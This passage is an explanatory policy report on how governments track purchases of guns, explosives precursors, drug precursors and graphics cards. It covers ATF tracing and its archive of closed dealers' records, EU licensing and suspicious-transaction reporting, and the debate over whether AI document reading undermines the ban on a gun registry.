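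Suppose police in Ohio stop a car in March 2026 and find a pistol under the seat. An officer sends the maker, model and serial number to ATF's National Tracing Center through eTrace, an online system that more than 10,300 American police agencies use. The center is the only U.S. facility that traces crime guns, and it may trace them only for a genuine criminal investigation.

The center's staff identify the maker from the markings and ask the company where the pistol went. The maker's records show a shipment to a wholesaler in June 2021, and the wholesaler's records show a sale to a gun shop that August. The shop's owner finds the serial number in the book, pulls the matching Form 4473, and gives the center the name of the person who bought the pistol in November 2021. The center passes the name to the police in Ohio.

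The officer now knows who bought the pistol new and that four years and four months passed between that sale and the traffic stop, an interval ATF calls the time-to-crime. The buyer might be the driver or a trafficker, but also someone who sold the pistol lawfully in 2023 or lost it to a burglar.

In fiscal 2024, ATF processed nearly 640,000 trace requests and counted 614,995 traces conducted, of which 464,325 identified a purchaser. The success rate was therefore 73% of requests or 76% of traces conducted. In fiscal 2014 it was 60% (210,312 of 350,063). Newer guns probably explain part of the improvement, since a recent sale is more likely to have left complete records.

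A dealer must answer a trace request within 24 hours, but a whole trace can take much longer. Schlangen cites an August 2022 NBC News report that routine traces took two weeks. The tracing center needs each seller's answer to find out whom to ask next, and a closed dealer's records may exist only as scanned pages that someone has to find and read.

### NTC Connect

Letting officials query the seller's computer can speed up a trace without creating a central registry. ATF offers makers, importers and wholesalers a free system for this called NTC Connect. A company that joins opens its electronic sales records to a secure web application. Staff at ATF's National Tracing Center enter a serial number and see where that gun went, without waiting for a company employee to look it up. They can search only by serial number, and the data stay with the company.

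In the example, NTC Connect could have replaced the inquiries to the maker and the wholesaler. It would probably not have helped with the last step, because the participants, according to ATF, are large makers, importers and wholesalers, whose records rarely name a private buyer. NTC Connect is good evidence that a government can query a private company's records one serial number at a time. But its participants are large companies that chose to join, so it is weak evidence that thousands of small shops would agree to the same arrangement.

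ATF's *Electronic records*, a proposed rule for dealers who want to stop using paper, makes the same division between the dealer's access and the government's. A dealer's system would have to be searchable by buyer's name, date, serial number and type of gun. It would also have to keep every correction as a new entry, so that no one could alter the record of an old sale without a trace. But if the dealer closed, the files would have to reach ATF with their search functions disabled, so that staff could convert them into static images.

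### Where the chain breaks

A trace normally ends at the first retail sale because federal law requires no record of what happens next. Someone who isn't in the business of selling guns can sell one to a neighbor without filling out Form 4473. Some private sellers ask a dealer to run a background check on their buyer, and the dealer may use the same form. ATF has proposed letting dealers destroy those forms after 90 days unless the FBI refuses the buyer. Keeping them longer would help investigators years later, but ATF reasons that it would discourage people from asking for the check, which federal rules don't require.

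In a straw purchase, the buyer passes the background check and then gives the gun to someone who would have failed it. A trace leads police to the straw buyer, who may name the real customer or say the gun was stolen. Licensed dealers must report a theft from their stock within 48 hours, but the federal system has no comparable record of guns that disappear from private homes.

A criminal can also grind off the serial number, though ATF's laboratory can sometimes recover enough of it to run a trace. Other guns never had a number. According to the Congressional Research Service, people who made guns for their own use did not have to mark them as of early 2024.

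Few firearm traces fail because a dealer discarded old records. Until August 2022, dealers could discard sales records after 20 years. In fiscal 2021, ATF closed 1,349 of 528,058 traces (0.26%) because the dealer had done so. That figure doesn't include traces that failed because dealers lost records by accident or never made them.

### What trace data have taught

Police and researchers also analyze traces in bulk to look for patterns that no single case would show. A short time-to-crime can be a sign of trafficking, since a pistol found at a crime scene two months after its sale may well have come from a straw purchase. For the 1.48 million guns that ATF traced to a purchaser from 2017 to 2021, the median time-to-crime was 1,293 days, or about three and a half years. The share of traced guns that police recovered within a year of purchase rose from 19.3% in 2017 to 32.3% in 2021.

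Americans bought guns in record numbers in 2020, so police would have found more new guns the next year even if traffickers had changed nothing. The data therefore can't establish that trafficking increased by more than half.

*Commerce in Firearms in the United States*, a 2000 report by ATF, found that about 1% of dealers had sold more than half of the guns the agency traced to active dealers in 1998. That finding helps inspectors decide where to look, but it doesn't show that those dealers broke the law. A busy shop near a city with a lot of gun crime will have many guns traced to it even if its owner follows every rule. To tell whether a dealer is careless or just large, a researcher needs to know how many guns it sold, but dealers don't report their total sales to ATF.

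Police decide which guns to trace, so the data are not a random sample. ATF warns that police don't trace every gun used in crime, and that not every gun they trace was used in one. A city that starts tracing every gun it recovers will appear to have a sudden increase in crime guns. The number of traces nationwide rose by 76% between fiscal 2014 and 2024, and an unknown part of that rise comes from changes in police practice. Time-to-crime is also biased, because ATF can calculate it only for traces that reach a purchaser. Old guns whose records have disappeared are left out, which makes the typical crime gun look newer than it is.

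The data also don't describe how criminals get their guns. When the Bureau of Justice Statistics surveyed prisoners in 2016, only 7% of those who had possessed a gun during their offense had bought it under their own name from a licensed dealer. Most traces therefore probably name someone other than the offender. They are useful because that person may be the first link to the offender or may appear in several traces.

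### The archive of closed dealers

The records stay dispersed only while the dealers stay in business. A dealer who closes without a successor must send the required records to the government within 30 days. ATF stores and scans these records, so it has an enormous central collection even though it is barred from centralizing dealers' records.

The archive held nearly 921 million records in November 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service, and about 1.3 billion images in June 2025, when about 6.8 million more were arriving each month. Edwards (2026), in *ATF Contends 1.4 Billion Firearm Records Do Not Constitute a Gun Registry*, reports the latest count as 1,414,088,513 records, of which ATF had digitized 92%. ATF counts images, so these totals don't measure the number of guns or gun owners. One sale can fill several pages, and one owner may have bought a dozen guns.

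Staff can look up a record by the dealer's licence number or the gun's serial number, then retrieve and read it manually, but they cannot search by the buyer's name. ATF stores each page as an image and does not run character recognition, which would make the text searchable. In 2024 Steven Dettelbach, then ATF's director, said on television that the agency pays to have the search function removed from its copy of Adobe Acrobat.

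Gun Owners of America, a lobbying group, considers this archive an illegal registry. Johnston (2022) argues the group's case in *ATF's Illegal Gun Owner Registry*, and Cloud (2026), a letter to ATF from Representative Michael Cloud and other members of Congress, uses similar language. Their most persuasive point is that the archive still contains all the names and addresses, and ATF has only switched off a feature that a later director could switch back on. Pratt (2026), in *Written Testimony* to a Senate committee, went further on the group's behalf, calling for the archive to be eliminated and linking registration to confiscation.

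Turnover among dealers strengthens the critics' case. Of 79,378 licensees that ATF examined, only 17% had held a licence for 20 years or more. Since 2022, dealers have had to keep every sales record until they close. If turnover stays this high and the rule remains in place, records of most retail gun sales will eventually reach the archive, decades before the guns wear out. In *NRA v. Reno*, the judges considered whether six months of background check records were comprehensive enough to be a registry. A court considering the same question about the archive might answer differently. Schlangen adds that courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, because the Supreme Court ended that doctrine in 2024.

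ATF argues that Congress requires closing dealers to hand over their records and forbids the agency to search them by name, and that it follows both rules. Robert Cekada, its current director, told senators during his confirmation that ATF "takes great care to ensure these records are not searchable by name". GAO audited ATF in 2016 and found problems with some of the agency's other systems, but concluded that the archive complied with the law. Even NRA-ILA (2022), the NRA's lobbying arm, described the database as unsearchable by an owner's personal information.

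ATF also relies heavily on the archive. In 2024, it used archive records more than 20 years old in 48,319 traces, which it puts at about 21% of all traces that relied on the archive. That implies roughly 230,000 archive traces, more than a third of all the traces ATF conducted that year. *The Debate Over the ATF Digitizing Gun Sales Records* (Schlangen, 2024) reports supporters' argument that scanning the records makes tracing faster and more accurate without changing what the law allows.

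Whether a scanned archive counts as a registry depends on what the law is meant to prevent. Officials cannot currently type in a name and get a list of guns, because the archive's search function is switched off, so it is not a registry if the law is meant to prevent such lookups. If the law is meant to keep the government from possessing the information at all, the archive became a registry long ago, and switching off the search did not change that. Theft is a third concern, and Edwards notes that ATF suffered a major cyberattack in 2026. The agency said the attackers had not reached the digitized records, but a thief who did could turn the search function on.

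### The proposal to destroy old records

On May 6, 2026, ATF proposed letting dealers destroy sales records after either 20 or 30 years. ATF would destroy the records of closed dealers 20 or 30 years after receiving them. The agency asked the public which period to choose, and comments closed on August 4. The rule was still a proposal in late September.

The change would partly restore an older rule. Dealers had to keep sales records permanently until 1985, when the requirement was cut to 20 years. It became permanent again in 2022. A limit on the archive would be new, because ATF has always kept closed dealers' records indefinitely. ATF says the change would save dealers money on storage, though it can't say how much, and that a smaller archive would ease fears of a registry. It estimates that 500 million of its images are more than 20 years old.

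ATF also argues that investigators need old records less and less. Its own figures support that only as a matter of percentages.

| Fiscal year | Traces that reached a purchaser | Used a record over 20 years old | Share | Used a record over 30 years old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 218,806 | 55,036 | 25% | 23,135 |
| 2018 | 296,135 | 59,327 | 20% | 26,600 |
| 2021 | 394,658 | 47,040 | 12% | 22,663 |
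| 2024 | 464,325 | 49,920 | 11% | 29,377 |

The share fell by more than half because traces of newer guns multiplied. The number of traces that needed a record over 20 years old hardly changed, and the number that needed one over 30 years old rose. ATF's totals elsewhere in the proposal imply 50,972 traces with records over 20 years old for 2025, but one table gives 24,885. The lower number matches the first half of fiscal 2026, so it appears to be in the wrong row.

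*ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable* (Parsons, 2026), written for the gun-control group Everytown, makes the same objection about shares and numbers. It also points out that gun makers could destroy their own sales records. This could do more damage than the figures indicate, because a trace starts with the maker, and a shop's record is of little use if nobody can find out which shop received the gun.

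ATF estimates that, at 2024 volumes, 49,920 traces a year would fail under a 20-year limit and 29,377 under a 30-year limit. The longer limit would save about 20,500 traces a year. The proposal's text gives the gain as almost 10,000, but that number covers only records between 25 and 30 years old.

Both estimates are probably too high for the first years of the rule. ATF appears to count a record's age from the sale, whereas the limit on the archive would run from the day the agency received the record. If a shop sold a gun in 2000 and closed in 2019, ATF could keep the record until 2039 under a 20-year limit. In 2024, 48,319 of the 49,920 traces that used old records relied on the archive, so shortening the period for shops that are still open would prevent few traces at first. The effect would grow as those shops closed and had fewer old records to hand over.

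Critics disagree about whether the proposal goes too far or not far enough. Lee, Frost and Mfume (2026), three House Democrats, wrote to ATF that the changes appeared to follow the advocacy of Gun Owners of America. That group and its allies in Congress want ATF to go much further. A pending bill would require the agency to destroy all of its records from closed dealers, and in September 2026 Cloud asked President Trump to have ATF destroy them.

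### Whether AI search makes the ban meaningless

ATF's main technical safeguard is that it has switched off character recognition, so its computers can't read the scanned pages. Current AI models can read images of documents, including handwriting, without that step. In a student working paper for a firearms research center at the University of Wyoming, Schlangen argues that such models could give the government everything a registry would provide without anyone building one.

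Schlangen distinguishes three things an official might be able to do: enter a person's name and learn which guns that person had probably bought, list the likely gun owners in an area, or go from a particular gun to its likely owner without today's manual trace. The first could come from reading the archive. The second might be possible even if the archive's pages were not searchable, because a model could combine multiple-sale reports, trace results and other federal data to estimate who owns guns. Schlangen worries about this because the White House's director of science policy said in 2025 that AI models would take in all of the government's data. The paper does not allege that any agency has used AI in this way.

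Cost is less of an obstacle to reading the archive than it once was. If a model could process an image for a tenth of a cent, reading the 1.3 billion digitized images would cost about $1.3 million. Errors would be a more serious obstacle. If the model misread the name on one image in a hundred, it would produce 13 million wrong entries, and officials could not identify them without checking the pages. Schlangen concedes both points but expects the barriers to shrink as models improve.

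Schlangen proposes that courts ask whether a system gives the government any of the three abilities reliably and at scale, regardless of how the data are stored. This test works well for searches by name but badly for the third ability, finding a gun's buyer from its serial number, because Congress lets ATF do that more than 460,000 times a year. Under the test, a slow trace would be legal, but a fast automated one might be an illegal registry.

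The spending law's existing ban on electronic retrieval by name applies whatever software is used, so an ATF employee who used an AI model to look up a person in the archive would be breaking the law. The law is less clear about a model that infers ownership from other data without opening the archive. But AI has mostly removed the practical protection that came from the pages being hard to read. If ATF destroyed the old pages, no later software or change of policy could bring the names back, but police would lose the traces that depend on those pages.

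## Licences and suspicion reports for explosives precursors and fertilizer

The European Union controls chemicals that can be made into bombs, but its rules do not create a list of the private customers who buy them. These customers either need a licence for the most dangerous products or cannot buy them. Many other chemicals stay on open shelves, and the main safeguard is that shop staff report purchases that make no sense to them. The system relies mainly on these reports to the authorities, unlike the American systems for cold medicine and guns.

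Regulators call chemicals that can be used to make explosives "explosives precursors". The European Union's current rules on them are in *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 on the marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2019), which has applied since February 2021. It replaced a 2013 regulation that legislators thought had not done enough to keep precursors from criminals. According to the European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025), terrorists used homemade explosives in several attacks between 2015 and 2019, including those in Paris, Brussels, Manchester and Lyon.

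### Restricted chemicals and watched chemicals

The regulation has two lists of nine chemicals each. Private customers may not buy chemicals on the first list above a set concentration, but they may buy those on the second at any concentration. Sellers must report suspicious purchases of chemicals on either list. Sulphuric acid, which is used in car batteries and some drain cleaners, is on the first list, and the rules for it change at two concentrations.

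| Strength of the acid | Who may buy it | What the seller must do |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 15% | Anyone | Report a suspicious purchase |
| Above 15%, up to 40% | Businesses, and private customers with a licence in countries that issue them | Check the business or the licence, keep the details, and report a suspicious purchase |
| Above 40% | Businesses only | Check the business, keep the details, and report a suspicious purchase |

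Legislators considered how much of a chemical is traded, how great a threat it poses, and whether a weaker version would still work for lawful uses. They allowed countries to license only four of the nine restricted chemicals. Private customers cannot buy the other five, which include the fertilizer ammonium nitrate, above the limit. EUbusiness notes that ammonium nitrate and sulphuric acid were new to the restricted list when the rules took effect.

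The ban covers possession and use as well as sale, so someone who gets a restricted chemical from a friend is breaking the law even if no shop made a mistake. A rule that only requires shops to log purchases would not cover that person.

Most countries do not issue licences. In the Commission's overview, 17 countries, including Norway, prohibit private purchases outright. Eight have some form of licensing, though Portugal licenses just one chemical. The entries for Austria, Germany and Spain give only the name of the national law.

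Where licences exist, an applicant must show a need for the chemical. Officials consider whether a substitute would work, how the applicant would store the product, and whether the applicant has a criminal record anywhere in the EU. They must refuse if they have reasonable grounds to doubt the stated purpose. A licence lasts at most three years, and officials can issue one for a single purchase.

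A model-aircraft flyer in Sweden might need a licence for engine fuel that contains more than 16% nitromethane. At each sale, the shop checks the flyer's identity and licence and writes the amount on the licence. The next shop can then see what the flyer has already bought, which makes it harder to split purchases between shops, even without a shared database. But this works only if every seller makes the entry, which is harder when goods arrive by post. An online seller can have the licence inspected on delivery or, if the customer agrees, check with the authority that issued it.

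The EU's 2013 regulation allowed something closer to an ordinary purchase log. A country could let shops sell certain restricted products to private customers who showed identification and signed a record of the sale. The 2019 regulation removed this option, leaving countries to choose between a ban and a licence. Legislators complained that the mix of national systems hindered trade and had not kept precursors from criminals, but they did not blame the registers specifically.

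### Checking that a business is a business

Companies and farmers can buy restricted chemicals without a licence, so a criminal has a reason to pose as one. Before selling to a business, the seller must ask for:

- proof of identity for the person who represents it
- its trade, name and address, and its tax or company registration number if it has one
- what it intends to do with the chemical

The seller then has to judge whether the intended use fits the buyer's trade. Strong acid for blocked drains is a plausible order from a plumber but not from a translation agency. By law, a seller who has reasonable doubts may refuse the sale and must report the order.

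The check on a regular customer is good for a year unless a new order differs significantly from earlier ones. If the plumber usually buys five litres and then asks for 200, the seller has to check again.

Sellers keep these details, along with those of licensed private customers, for 18 months and must show them to inspectors or police on request. This creates a purchase log, spread across the sellers, that covers only businesses and licence holders. Legislators chose 18 months because an attack may come long after the purchase, but they did not want records kept longer than investigators and inspectors need them. American shops must keep records of cold-medicine and gun sales for longer.

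Anyone with a demonstrable need for the chemical in their work counts as a professional user, even if the work is part-time. The size of a farmer's land does not matter. This rule protects smallholders, who would otherwise need a licence or have to go without the chemical, but it also makes the status fairly easy to claim.

### Two customers for the same solvent

Acetone is a solvent in nail-polish remover and paint thinner and is on the list of chemicals that anyone may buy. A woman repairing a fibreglass boat takes five litres to the till, asks which gloves to wear, and pays by card. The shop does not ask for her name or make any record beyond the receipt.

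An hour later, a man wants forty litres. He says that it is for cleaning but can't say what he is cleaning. When the assistant asks for his name he refuses, and he wants to pay with a thick roll of banknotes. The regulation lists five warning signs:

1. The customer is unclear about the intended use.
2. The customer seems unfamiliar with that use or cannot explain it plausibly.
3. The quantity, concentration or combination of products is unusual for a lawful purpose.
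4. The customer won't show identification or give an address.
5. The customer insists on an unusual method of payment, such as a large amount of cash.

The man shows all five to some degree. None of them is proof, but one may be enough if the circumstances justify suspicion. The assistant may sell him the acetone or refuse, but either way the shop must report him within 24 hours of considering the transaction suspicious. The report goes to a national contact point that is open day and night. Since the shop has no duty to identify acetone buyers, the report may contain only a description and perhaps a number plate.

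European shops can decide whether to refuse a suspicious sale. If a shop completes the sale and reports it, police have a chance to see where the chemical goes, but the buyer also leaves with it. Automatic blocking deprived police of this kind of evidence in some American cold-medicine cases.

This arrangement is demanding for shop staff. They have to know which products contain a listed chemical, and the regulation suggests putting that information in the barcode. Their employer must instruct them and be able to prove to inspectors that it has done so. Staff also have to recognise what quantity is unusual for a particular customer, such as a boat owner, which a barcode can't show. A hardware store assistant has to judge a stranger's story, often with a queue waiting, while a pharmacy clerk who uses NPLEx can follow the answer on the screen. The assistant may find a nervous customer who speaks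 the language badly more suspicious than a criminal who has rehearsed.

Even careful staff would mostly report innocent people, because so few customers are dangerous. Suppose a chain sells watched chemicals to a million buyers in a year, and ten of them mean harm. If staff report half of those ten and one in a thousand of the others, they will send about 1,005 reports, of which only five concern a real plot. If staff report innocent customers twice as often, the police will receive about 2,000 reports that still include only those five. A large number of reports is therefore not, by itself, evidence of success.

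A register of everyone who bought acetone would have the same problem on a much larger scale. It would list the boat owner and nearly everyone else who has stripped paint, and it would have to comply with EU data-protection law. But without a register, nobody can add up one person's purchases across shops. A buyer who takes five litres from each of eight shops, with a good explanation ready, may never be reported. After an attack, investigators would have to rely on payment records, cameras and online orders. French police identified the suspect in the Lyon bombing partly through his online orders, which the sellers had kept for their own commercial reasons.

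The regulation also requires sellers, professional users and licensed private owners to report significant losses and thefts of the chemicals within 24 hours of discovering them. US federal law places no such duty on private gun owners.

### Online marketplaces

A marketplace such as Amazon sells some goods itself and hosts other companies that sell through its site. When it only hosts the seller, the regulation treats it as an intermediary. It must tell sellers about their duties and help them comply, for example by providing a tool for checking licences. It does not have to check customers' identities itself, but it must look for suspicious transactions and report them within 24 hours, as a shop would.

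Legislators did not require marketplaces to monitor everything their users do. A marketplace that misses a suspicious order is not liable under the regulation if it had reasonable procedures for detecting such orders.

Two of the five warning signs depend on talking to the customer, so a website can rarely detect them. It can detect some of the others better than a shop can. If a customer orders small amounts from three sellers on the same site, each seller has a record of only one order, but the marketplace has all three, so it has in effect already pooled the sellers' records. It can't make this comparison if the customer places some of the orders on a second site.

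Two attacks in Britain in 2017, before these duties existed, show how hard it can be for an online seller to spot a suspicious purchase. Ahmed Hassan, who left a bomb on a train at Parsons Green in London, had ordered one of the chemicals from Amazon with a gift voucher won as a student prize. The brothers behind the Manchester Arena bombing had relatives and acquaintances order chemicals for them. In an automated check, each of these straw purchases would have looked like a first order from an ordinary household.

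### The British licence

Great Britain began licensing private buyers in 2014, under EU law, and kept the system after leaving the EU. Anyone who wants a regulated chemical for private use applies to the Home Office, the interior ministry, for an explosives precursors and poisons licence. The seller must see the licence and matching photo identification, and write the details of the sale on the licence. A private individual who possesses a regulated chemical without a licence can go to prison for up to two years.

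Britain's system closely resembles the licensing in some EU countries, and sellers must likewise report suspicious transactions. It differs from the EU's mainly in having one national authority and a single licence for explosives precursors and dangerous poisons. EU countries can choose whether to accept each other's licences. In October 2023, new British rules extended the reporting duty to online marketplaces and tightened the checks on business customers, which brought Britain's rules closer to the EU's.

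From Victorian times, British sellers of poisons had to record the customer's name, address and stated purpose in a purchase log called the poisons book, which the customer signed. The Deregulation Act 2015 ended that requirement when it brought poisons and explosives precursors under one licence.

The book recorded buyers whom nobody had vetted, and it was most useful after a poisoning. Under the licence, officials vet the buyer before any sale, so the shop only has to compare the buyer's face with a document, but an official must decide every application. This is manageable for strong acids, which few private individuals need, but it would be much harder for cold medicine, which far more people buy.

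### Plots that sellers reported, and plots they missed

Some suspicion reports have worked. In February 2004, staff at a self-storage depot in London told the police that a customer was storing 600 kilograms of ammonium nitrate fertilizer there. Officers replaced it with a harmless substance and watched the customer's group before arresting its members, five of whom later received life sentences. The decisive report came from the storage company rather than the agricultural merchant that had sold the fertilizer a few months earlier.

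In 2011 a chemical supplier in North Carolina told the FBI about an order from Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Texas who said he needed the product for research. A freight company also had doubts about the delivery and alerted the local police. Aldawsari had by then obtained other chemicals from other suppliers, so a refusal alone would not have exposed the plan. A federal court sentenced him to life in prison.

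In 2015, staff at a hardware store in Frankfurt, Germany, reported a couple who had bought an unusual amount of hydrogen peroxide and given a false name. The police put the couple under surveillance, arrested them, and found a pipe bomb. The court convicted the husband of explosives and weapons offences but found insufficient proof that he had been planning a terrorist attack.

Successes like these become public because arrests and trials follow. They show that sellers can notice a dangerous buyer, but not what share of dangerous buyers go unnoticed.

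Anders Behring Breivik, who carried out the July 2011 attacks in Norway, is the best-known example of a buyer who passed as a professional. He had registered a farming company and rented a farm. In May 2011 an agricultural cooperative delivered about six tonnes of fertilizer to him, an ordinary order for a working farm. In July he killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo and then 69 in a shooting on the island of Utøya.

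Today's business check would probably not have stopped him. He could have shown identification and a company registration number, and a seller would expect a farmer to fertilize fields. The check establishes that a business exists and that its order makes sense, but someone willing to spend months setting up a cover business can meet both conditions. A visit to the farm might have revealed more, but the seller has no duty to make one.

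Breivik's name did appear on another list, which Norwegian customs sent to the security police and which covered customers of an online chemical seller in Poland. The official commission that investigated the attacks concluded in 2012 that the security police could have learned of him earlier, but it did not find grounds for saying that they could and should have prevented the attacks. His purchase was one small order among many similar ones, and an official would have had to look further to see anything unusual in it.

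The EU regulation requires governments to send the Commission yearly figures on suspicious transactions, thefts, licences and inspections, with online and offline reports counted separately. These figures can reveal a country where sellers report nothing, which would suggest that they don't know the rules. But the figures omit purchases that staff should have reported and did not, so they can't be used to calculate the share of suspicious purchases that is reported.

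Test purchases could show how often sellers report suspicious buyers. An official poses as a customer, asks for too much of a chemical, gives a poor explanation, and checks whether a report arrives. If forty out of a hundred shops send one, the regulator has a rough detection rate for clumsy buyers, though not for careful ones. The regulation requires governments to tell the Commission how many inspections they carried out and how many sellers those inspections covered, but not to report a detection rate.

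The regulation required the Commission to evaluate the rules by February 2, 2026. The Commission held a public consultation from March to June 2025 and was still working on the evaluation that November.

The Commission can add chemicals to the watched list and change the concentration limits without new legislation. It did neither from July 2019 to October 2023, according to an earlier Commission report summarized in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2023)710* (2023). Its expert committee had considered several new substances and decided that no change was necessary. The report described the threat from homemade explosives as still high and evolving.

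Continued use of homemade explosives does not prove that the controls have failed. Some people may have given up or built something weaker because they couldn't get what they wanted, and a count of attacks would not show this. There is also no comparison like the one between American states that restricted cold medicine at different times, and terrorist bombings are too rare for a difference between countries to be strong evidence.

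### The American ammonium nitrate log that never started

On September 30, 1994, a man who called himself Mike Havens bought a ton of ammonium nitrate fertilizer from a farmers' cooperative in Kansas. The following April, Timothy McVeigh's truck bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City. FBI agents found the cooperative's receipt, with McVeigh's fingerprint on it, at the home of his accomplice Terry Nichols. The receipt became evidence against both men even though the buyer had given a false name.

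Congress took more than twelve years to respond with a nationwide control on such sales. The Secure Handling of Ammonium Nitrate Act, passed in December 2007, ordered the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to regulate them. DHS asked for public comment in 2008 and published a proposed rule in August 2011. Under that rule, a sale of 25 pounds or more would have worked as follows.

1. The buyer applies to DHS in advance and gives personal details, which the department compares with the government's terrorist watch list.
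2. If DHS finds no match, it issues a registration number. Sellers have to register too.
3. At the sale, the seller checks the buyer's photo identification and confirms the number with DHS online or by telephone.
4. The seller records the date, the quantity and the buyer's details, and keeps the record for two years.
5. If any of the fertilizer is stolen or goes missing, the seller reports it to the authorities within a day.

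The proposal would have combined a central registry of people allowed to buy with dispersed records of what they bought. The buyer using the name "Mike Havens" would have needed a real identity document and a registration number. McVeigh could still have applied in his own name, and a watch list stops only people the authorities already suspect. The proposal had no limit on quantity, so a registered buyer could have split an order among ten sellers without any of them knowing.

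DHS never issued a final rule. One obstacle was cost, which DHS estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars over ten years, and farm suppliers objected to the burden. Another was that ammonium nitrate comes in many mixtures, and DHS had to set a threshold that covered those usable in explosives without also covering harmless ones. In 2019 the department was still publishing technical work on which products to cover and asking for comments.

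A more basic objection to the 2007 Act was that it covered only ammonium nitrate. In 2018 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks*, a study commissioned by DHS. It ranked precursors by how dangerous and accessible they were, and recommended controls that cover several chemicals at once, because a buyer who cannot get one can switch to another.

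The committee found that retail shops and online sellers were the weakest part of the American system, since most federal controls applied further up the supply chain. It compared a ban on sales to private customers, licences, a purchase registry, and voluntary measures such as training for shop staff. A ban would restrict access most, but it would also affect every hobbyist. A registry would leave the goods available and help mainly with investigations. The committee did not choose a mandatory option and asked DHS to analyse the costs and benefits more rigorously first.

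Controls further up the supply chain have since weakened. From 2007, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required plants and warehouses with large stocks of dangerous chemicals to report them to DHS. The riskiest sites had to protect the chemicals against theft and have their workers checked against the terrorist watch list. Congress let the program's legal authority expire on July 28, 2023. The House had voted almost unanimously to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage. After it expired, inspectors could no longer enforce the standards, and DHS stopped checking workers' names.

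Even while it was in force, the program relied on owners to report their own holdings. A fertilizer depot in West, Texas, held far more ammonium nitrate than the reporting threshold but had not told DHS. The department learned of the depot only after it exploded in April 2013, killing 15 people. A register of large holders needs a second source, such as suppliers' sales records, to identify holders who have not registered.

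### Drug precursors above the shop counter

Makers of illegal drugs also obtain chemicals in quantities that no pharmacy sells, so governments monitor orders between companies. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025) describes the EU's current system, which sorts the controlled chemicals into four categories. The first contains chemicals that form the core of a drug's molecule and are essential to making the drug. The second contains less sensitive chemicals, and the third contains bulk chemicals that are also common in industry. The fourth covers medicines containing ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, but only in trade with countries outside the EU.

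The stricter categories restrict both buyers and sellers. A flavouring company needs a licence to buy a drum of a chemical in the first category, and its supplier may sell only to licensed customers. Each company must name an employee responsible for compliance, secure its premises, keep transaction records for three years, and report suspicious transactions. Exporters may have to notify the authorities in the destination country before the goods leave.

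American companies that handle listed chemicals must also tell the Drug Enforcement Administration about any order of extraordinary size, or one with an unusual method of payment or delivery. A wholesaler has relatively few customers, knows what most of them make, and has a history of their purchases, so it can recognize such an order more easily than a shop assistant can. A corrupt employee or a front company can still place a convincing order.

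The greater difficulty is that criminals can order unlisted chemicals. Designer precursors are close chemical relatives of controlled ones, made to avoid the controls, with no known lawful use outside research. Bąkowski (2026), in *Proposed EU regulation on drug precursors*, writes that developments in drug markets have strained a system that lists substances one at a time. Officials can add a chemical only after they know about it, and by then a producer may have moved to another. Countries including the United States, Canada, Mexico and China now control whole families of related chemicals instead.

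The EU has meanwhile kept adding individual substances. According to EUDA (2026), the EU's drugs agency, controls on nine more precursors apply from September 18, 2026. Eight of them are used to make synthetic stimulants called cathinones.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a single law to replace the EU's two regulations on drug precursors, one for trade inside the EU and one for trade with other countries. According to the European Parliament's *Monitoring and controlling drug precursors*, the law would include special rules for designer precursors and move procedures to a central electronic system, which the Commission expects to make compliance cheaper.

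Two parliamentary committees backed an amended version by 85 votes to four, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026). They supported a ban on designer precursors, with exceptions for research. Suppliers of some higher-risk chemicals would have to register once they dealt in more than a set quantity, and companies would have to report suspicious transactions even in chemicals not yet listed. Officials could learn about a new precursor sooner from these reports, if sellers recognize a chemical that no official has warned them about.

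The committees also wanted marketplaces to verify a seller's authorization before its listing goes live. The explosives regulation requires marketplaces only to help sellers comply and to report suspicious orders. Checking sellers before listing is easier to enforce than checking each buyer, because a site has far fewer sellers than customers and can remove a seller that fails.

Negotiators for the European Parliament and EU governments agreed on the new rules in early December 2026, according to the Albanian news report *BE-ja shtrëngon kontrollet mbi kimikatet që prodhojnë drogë, ndalohen prekursorët 'dizajner'* (24 Orë, 2026). Both sides still have to formally adopt the text before it becomes law.

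## What GPU sellers must record now, and what registry proposals would add

Federal export rules do not require an American shop to record the name of a local customer who buys a graphics card. Those rules apply when a chip leaves the country or changes hands abroad. The shop may still know who the buyer was, but only if it collected the details for its own purposes or to comply with an unrelated law.

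One such law requires a US business that receives more than $10,000 in cash for one purchase, or for several connected ones, to check the buyer's identity and report the payment to the tax authorities. Nvidia's RTX 5090, the top gaming card of the generation launched in January 2025, had a list price of $1,999. A seller would therefore have to report a cash sale of six at that price, but the law doesn't require reports of credit card sales of any size.

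### What shops and card makers already know

Gun traces depend on serial numbers, and graphics cards have them too. The card's manufacturer prints the number on a label and uses it to handle warranty claims. Many gaming cards are made by firms such as Asus or MSI, which buy the chip from Nvidia and number the finished card in their own way. The chip also has an electronic identifier, which the owner can read with Nvidia's management software. That identifier doesn't match anything on the label, so an investigator with only a photograph of the card can't determine the identifier.

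Suppose customs officers find 40 gaming cards hidden in a shipping container. The card maker can probably tell them which distributor received the cards, and the distributor can probably name the retailer. The retailer can name a buyer only if its cashiers scanned each serial number at the sale, as some shops do to stop customers from returning a different card than they bought. The law requires gun makers and dealers to record each of these transfers, but tracing a gaming card depends on what each company chooses to record.

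Some shops have also limited how many cards one customer could buy. During the shortage of 2020 to 2022, the American chain Micro Center restricted buyers to one card per household, and the online shop Newegg held lotteries for the right to buy. Some stores checked photo ID so that nobody could claim two places in a queue. In February 2025 Nvidia offered some of its scarce new cards to people who had opened an Nvidia account before the launch, with a limit of one each.

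A household limit counts two relatives at the same address as one buyer, which the cold-medicine database does not. But each retailer enforced its own limit, so a customer could still buy a second card from a competitor. The shops wanted to share out scarce stock and keep it from resellers, so they had no reason to keep the records afterwards. Shops are usually glad to sell one customer ten cards when they have plenty in stock.

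### The export rules after November 2026

Exporters have legal duties to record and report. Long-standing US rules require them to keep transaction records for five years, longer than European sellers of explosives precursors or American pharmacies must keep theirs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, adds to what exporters must find out about their customers. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, so the details may change.

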